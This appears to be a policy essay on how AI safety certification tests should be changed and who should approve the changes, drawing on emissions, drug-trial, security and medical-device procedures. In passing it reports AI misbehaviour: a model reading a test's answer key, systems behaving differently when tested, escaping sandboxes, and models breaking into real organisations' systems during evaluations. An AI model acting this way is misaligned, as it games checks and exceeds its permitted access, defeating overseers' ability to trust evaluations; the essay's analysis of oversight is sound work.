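Only part of AI evaluation needs a stable method. In exploratory evaluation, evaluators look for failures that nobody has thought of, so they should change tasks, prompts and tools whenever they have a better idea. Confirmatory evaluation supports a certificate by testing a stated claim, and the assessor has to fix the protocol beforehand.

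According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a confirmatory plan should name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result. If a language model grades the answers, the plan should also give the grader's version and prompt and explain how to handle disagreements. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting evaluations, records whether the evaluators publicly registered their design before they built the test.

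Evaluators often combine the two activities in a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. Suppose a chatbot complies with 10% of dangerous requests, and an assessor who tries 200 of them finds 20 failures. The developer trains the chatbot to refuse those 20, and a second run on the same 200 requests finds no failures. If the requests in the second run had been new, this result would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1.5%. But because they were reused, the true rate is still about 10% if the training didn't carry over to other requests.

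The exploration was worth doing because it found 20 real failures, but it can't also serve as the confirmation. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates content, did not allow its researchers to reveal their formal test set, tune a later version of the system on it, and then present the same set as independent evidence. The researchers also limited the number of changes to the system and recorded every failed attempt.

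A mixed exercise is less of a problem when the search makes a pass harder. Suppose an assessor tries ten harnesses on the same dangerous-capability test and fails the system if it exceeds the limit with any of them. In the earlier test, which allows four successes on twenty tasks, the safe system passes 96% of the time with one harness. With ten equally good harnesses and independent results, it passes only about 64% of the time. The dangerous system's chance of passing also falls, from 0.6%. The search produces more false fails but doesn't weaken a pass, provided the assessor can't stop early because the results look reassuring.

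Exploratory results can also be enough to block or withdraw a certificate. If a tester finds an attack that works and can reproduce it, no pre-registered study is needed to show that the safeguards can fail. A search that finds nothing supports a much weaker conclusion, because nobody knows how likely it was to find a failure. METR's current search for overlooked misbehaviour at OpenAI is exploratory, so finding nothing won't count as a pass.

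A certificate still depends on exploration, because a confirmatory test covers only the dangers that someone has already listed. It makes sense to turn each new failure that exploration finds into a task in the next version of the test.

The rapid arrival of new models can help keep exploratory and confirmatory testing separate. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first explored 14 existing models with 11 configurations each. They then registered their full protocol, including a rule for which future models would count. They used the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, for the confirmatory test and treated five later releases as exploratory follow-ups.

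An assessor could develop a safety test in the same way, tuning it on existing models, registering it and applying it unchanged to the next one. The assessor could keep the tasks secret and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would later prove that nobody had altered it. The main risk is a false pass, because a fixed harness may suit the new model badly, as ARC Prize's Standard harness did with Astra. The plan should therefore fix the amount of elicitation effort and the practice tasks, but leave the prompts and tools open until the elicitation is done.

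## Who may approve a change to the test, and by what procedure?

Registering a protocol stops an assessor from changing a test unnoticed, but someone still has to decide which changes are justified. In AI evaluation, whoever runs the test usually decides. Carmakers, drug companies and makers of security products work under procedures that specify who decides and what evidence the decision requires.

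### Converting car emissions

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer sells. Until 2017, laboratories measured these emissions on a driving cycle called NEDC. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that the gap between official and real-world figures had grown from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% by 2015. The EU therefore introduced a more demanding test, WLTP, for new models from September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later.

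The emissions target of 95 grams per kilometre had been set for the old test, so applying it to results from the new test, WLTP, would have tightened it without a vote. Under a 2017 implementing regulation, manufacturers tested cars on the new cycle, and a simulation program called CO2MPAS calculated what each car would have emitted on the old one. The manufacturer also declared an old-cycle value, which stood if the program's figure was no more than 4% above it. For example, a declared value of 100 grams stood if the program calculated 103, but if it calculated 106, the car had to undergo a physical laboratory test on the old cycle.

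From 2021 the EU moved the targets themselves to the new scale, using each manufacturer's results from 2020, when both figures existed for every car:

new target = old target × (average on the new test / average on the old test).

If a manufacturer's cars averaged 100 grams on the old test and 120 on the new one, its target rose from 95 grams to 114, so it was about 5% over its target on either test.

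This formula gave manufacturers a reason to overstate their emissions on the new test. If the same company had declared 126 grams instead of the true 120, its target would have been 119.7, and it could later have come within 0.3 grams of that target just by declaring the true figure. In 2018 the European Commission found that declared WLTP values were on average about 4.5% higher than measured ones. The EU then used measured values to set the starting point for later targets.

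An AI developer would have the same incentive if it supplied the runs used to convert a danger threshold. A high score for last year's model on the new test raises the converted threshold, which makes it easier for next year's model to pass. An outside assessor should therefore do those runs.

### Planning the change in advance

Drug trials allow changes during the test. In 2019 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines an adaptive trial as one with changes that are planned in advance and based on accumulating data from the trial. The researchers might stop early, add patients or drop a dose. They have to limit the chance of wrongly concluding that the drug works, and the people running the trial should not see the comparative results while it continues.

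Planning matters because every extra look at the data is another chance for a false positive. If researchers test a useless drug at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, they will wrongly declare success about 14% of the time. To prevent this, they set a stricter level for each look. PARADIGM-HF, a trial of a heart failure drug in 8,442 patients, stopped early in 2014, after a median follow-up of 27 months, because the benefit had crossed a boundary the researchers had set beforehand.

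The same arithmetic applies to giving an AI system a second chance. In the earlier ten-attempt test, which allows two successes, a dangerous system passes 5.5% of the time. If an assessor responds to a fail by running ten new attempts and counting only those, the figure rises to 10.6%. But the assessor could plan for two rounds from the start and allow only one success in each:

| Rule | Dangerous system passes | Safe system passes |
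|---|---|---|
| One round, two successes allowed | 5.5% | 93% |
| Unplanned second round, two successes allowed | 10.6% | 99.5% |
| Planned second round, one success allowed in each | 2.1% | 93% |

The planned version more than halves the false passes and fails no more safe systems. It requires up to ten more attempts and still assumes that attempts are independent.

Trial rules help less with a change that nobody foresaw. An assessor who discovers halfway through a test that the model is reading the answer key has to act, even though this wasn't in any plan.

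### Changes to the product

The next two procedures govern changes to the product rather than to the test. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Each certificate covers one version of a product, so the standard has "assurance continuity" rules for updates. The manufacturer writes an impact analysis, and the body that issued the certificate decides whether the change is minor or major. It extends the certificate to the new version after a minor change, but a major change requires independent evaluators to repeat the affected parts of the evaluation.

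Rearranging the menus on a firewall's administrator screen is probably a minor change, but adding remote login is a major one because it gives outsiders a new way in. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, so a company can't avoid re-evaluation by splitting an update into small pieces.

The EU's version of the scheme also provides for reassessing a product that hasn't changed, because attackers may have found new methods since the original evaluation. Its certificates normally last no more than five years.

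The manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application.

The 2019 FDA discussion paper that led to these plans gives the example of software that warns intensive care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies, and an update that achieves this can go ahead. If the manufacturer finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance and wants to advertise this, it needs a new review, because the plan didn't cover that claim.

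Three features of the FDA's process carry over to AI tests: somebody other than the developer classifies the changes, small changes are assessed together, and a regulator can approve a type of change in advance. The evidence has to be different, though, because the FDA uses a fixed test to judge a changed product. An assessor who changes a test has to run unchanged models on both versions of it.

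Certification also needs a different line between minor and major changes than the one in Inspect Evals, which raises a test's version number for any change that can affect results. For a certification, a change to a test is minor only if it can't turn a fail into a pass.

### What AI rules require

The most detailed rules are in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and signatories promise tests with internal validity (the result isn't an artefact of a flawed test), external validity (the result carries over to conditions outside the test) and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices from fields such as psychology and biology that may promote all three, though the list is preliminary.

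The code requires a developer to update its report on a model if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents, new tools, a larger computing budget during use, changes in how people use the model, and developments that undermine the external validity of the original tests or materially improve testing methods. A finding like OpenAI's, that two settings nearly tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, could trigger this requirement if it concerned a dangerous capability.

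Developers also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. One exception is for models whose capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report. But a test can lose its validity even when the model stays the same. In that case, the developer has to update the report only if it recognises that the evidence has weakened.

Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test a model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the signatory searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the signatory has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or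 minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

That comparison can mislead if the benchmark has changed. Suppose the reference model scored 40% last year and the new model scores 38% on a revised version. If the reference model would score only 30% on the revised version, the new model is more capable and shouldn't have been exempt. Samwald and colleagues call for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, but the conditions for the exemption don't explicitly require running both models on the same version. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the assessment it skipped.

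The code doesn't require outside approval for a new test. When a developer changes its framework, it has to record what changed, why and when, with a version number, and give the EU's AI Office access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming the change. A change is confirmed once it has received the approvals required by the applicable governance procedures, so the AI Office learns of it after the decision.

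California's SB 53 relies on disclosure too. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds, their use of third parties and how they revisit and update the framework (DLA Piper, 2025). They must update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers must also summarise third-party evaluations in their public reports. But they don't have to commission any. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits.

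*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. The researchers who wrote it, some of whom sympathise with the law, expect California to need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. They also mention similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois's SB 315.

Two other California measures focus more on the assessors. The state's rules for designating verification organisations under SB 813 could require an organisation to get approval before it changes a test. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, provided for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for the public to report auditors' misconduct. The register would help a regulator identify who had changed a test, but wouldn't show whether the change was sound.

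The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company could weaken the requirements attached to a danger threshold and still pass such an audit, provided its controls worked as the company now intended.

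Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing methodology. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The accord's closest equivalent to an approver is the board committee, which will receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes any problems, but the committee is part of the company whose model is being tested.

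CNA reports that on December 3 the companies set the December 31 deadline for hiring auditors and promised minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold the first meeting of each board committee by the same date. An auditor could therefore start up to a month before the standards exist. This may be useful if the auditor helps to improve them, but an auditor who helped write a standard is in a weaker position to criticise it later.

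The US government uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models it asks to see before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the models while cleared agencies still make the final decision. Adding an assessor would take more time, but the centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff.

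### Should the standard move with the technology?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes his call for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" and cites a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body. In Dublin in October, Hassabis asked for certification that changes with the technology and stays proportionate to the risks "as we see it".

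There is a strong case for letting the certifying body change its tests. At the pace of AI progress METR has measured, a standard that takes two years to revise will mostly apply to systems no longer in use. Companies also have time to optimise for a published test that stays the same, as carmakers did with the old driving cycle. Models that recognise familiar tests make the problem worse. A body that could not change its tests would keep issuing certificates after its own experts had stopped believing in them.

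Brinsa, who runs a consultancy, replies that the important word in Hassabis's phrase is "we", because whoever interprets the evidence has power over a company that needs a certificate to release a model. To keep "dynamic certification" from becoming "a polite term for private negotiation", Brinsa wants independent assessment of any major jump in autonomy under criteria published in advance.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute's differing analyses of the Mythos 5 incident support this concern, since each could have reached its conclusion honestly. If the criteria are still unsettled when a model is waiting for release, the developer can argue for the interpretation that suits it, and outsiders have no earlier text to check the result against. A body that depends on a few large companies for funding and expertise would find it hard to refuse them every time.

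The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a body can publish its rules for changing a test and still be free to change it. FINRA itself changes its rules through a published procedure. It has to file the changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, which publishes them for comment. Most changes need the Commission's approval. Routine ones can take effect on filing, but the Commission can suspend them within 60 days. A body that copied FINRA in full would therefore have a public regulator above it and a published procedure for changes.

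Speed remains a problem. The Commission can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested rule. At the recent pace measured by METR, time horizons would grow nearly fivefold in that time. Hassabis's supporters could reasonably accept public criteria and still object to such a wait, especially for a danger that nobody foresaw. The best answer is to let a body tighten a test immediately but require it to wait before loosening one.

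A good procedure for changing tests also achieves little if failing a test has no consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities. Her organisation's explainer, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that evaluations that measure what assessors want are still notoriously difficult to build. That difficulty is a reason to allow changes, since such tests will need frequent repair, but also a reason to control them, since each repair is a chance to bargain over the test.

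### A procedure assembled from the parts

The procedure below combines the car, drug, security and medical device procedures with the EU code and the critics' proposals. No existing rule contains it, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

Each certificate would start with a dated version of the test and a claim that names the dangerous capability or behaviour, the level that counts as dangerous, and the system that passed. Brinsa argues that approval should apply to a specific combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. An assistant that drafts emails for a person to review and an agent that sends them may use the same model, but they need separate claims.

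An approver outside the developer, named on the certificate, would decide on changes to the test. The approver shouldn't be the person who wrote the change or depend on the developer for income, and should publish the reasons for each decision. How much the approver does would depend on the change:

| Change to the test | Who decides, and when | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| It can't affect a verdict, such as a new file format | The assessor, who records it | Rescoring stored outputs leaves every verdict the same |
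| The approved plan covers it, such as swapping in reserve tasks from the same random pool | The assessor, who notifies the approver | The checks named in the plan |
| It urgently makes passing harder, such as closing a route by which a model avoids a dangerous task | The assessor, at once, with the approver's review to follow | Reasons why it can't help a dangerous system pass |
| Anything else, such as a new harness, task suite or threshold | The approver, after an overlap period | Results from both versions on the same systems |

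During the overlap period, the assessor runs both versions, and a system has to pass both. An unsafe system is then no more likely to pass than it would be on either version alone. A safe system may also be less likely to pass. If it passes each version 96% of the time, it will pass both between 92% and 96% of the time, depending on how often it fails both. If the old version is failing systems because of a plain error, the approver can retire it early.

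The harder decision is when to drop the old version. The approver needs evidence that the new version doesn't pass systems that the old one would rightly have failed. Suppose 14 systems failed the old version and all of them also fail the new one. Even if they were a random sample, this would show with 95% confidence only that the new version passes fewer than about 19% of such systems. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 systems, more than most assessors have. They could add older checkpoints or vary the token budget, but results from variants of one model provide less evidence than results from the same number of independent models. The approver will often have to rely partly on judgement, and the published reasons should make that clear.

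A certificate would also need events that reopen it. Most of these come from the EU code and from Brinsa's proposal:

- The system gets new tools, permissions or a larger budget than the test allowed.
- Somebody defeats a safeguard or escapes a sandbox on which the claim depended.
- The system, or a similar one, is involved in a serious incident.
- Evidence emerges that tasks leaked, that a grader made mistakes, or that the system behaves differently when tested.
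- A better way of running the test substantially raises the scores of comparable systems.

The last two events can affect many certificates at once. In September 2026, after several of its models broke into real organisations' systems during evaluations, Anthropic wrote, "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us." Under this procedure, that admission would reopen every certificate that relied on the same kind of auditing, including those for models with no known incident.

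When a certificate is reopened, a narrow change might need only a targeted check, while a large increase in autonomy would need a full independent assessment. The approver would then confirm, restrict or withdraw the certificate by a fixed date. An expiry date ensures a review even if nobody notices an event that should have reopened the certificate. A validity period of five years may suit a smart card, but the EU code's six months is a better starting point for a frontier model.

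Developers might object that they can't plan around a certificate that an outsider could reopen at any time. Publishing the list of events that would trigger a review partly answers this objection, because developers would know the triggers in advance and control some of them. A more serious weakness is that, in a voluntary system, a developer whose approver refuses to loosen a test can take its next model to an assessor with an easier one, unless a regulator or a large customer insists on the original certificate.
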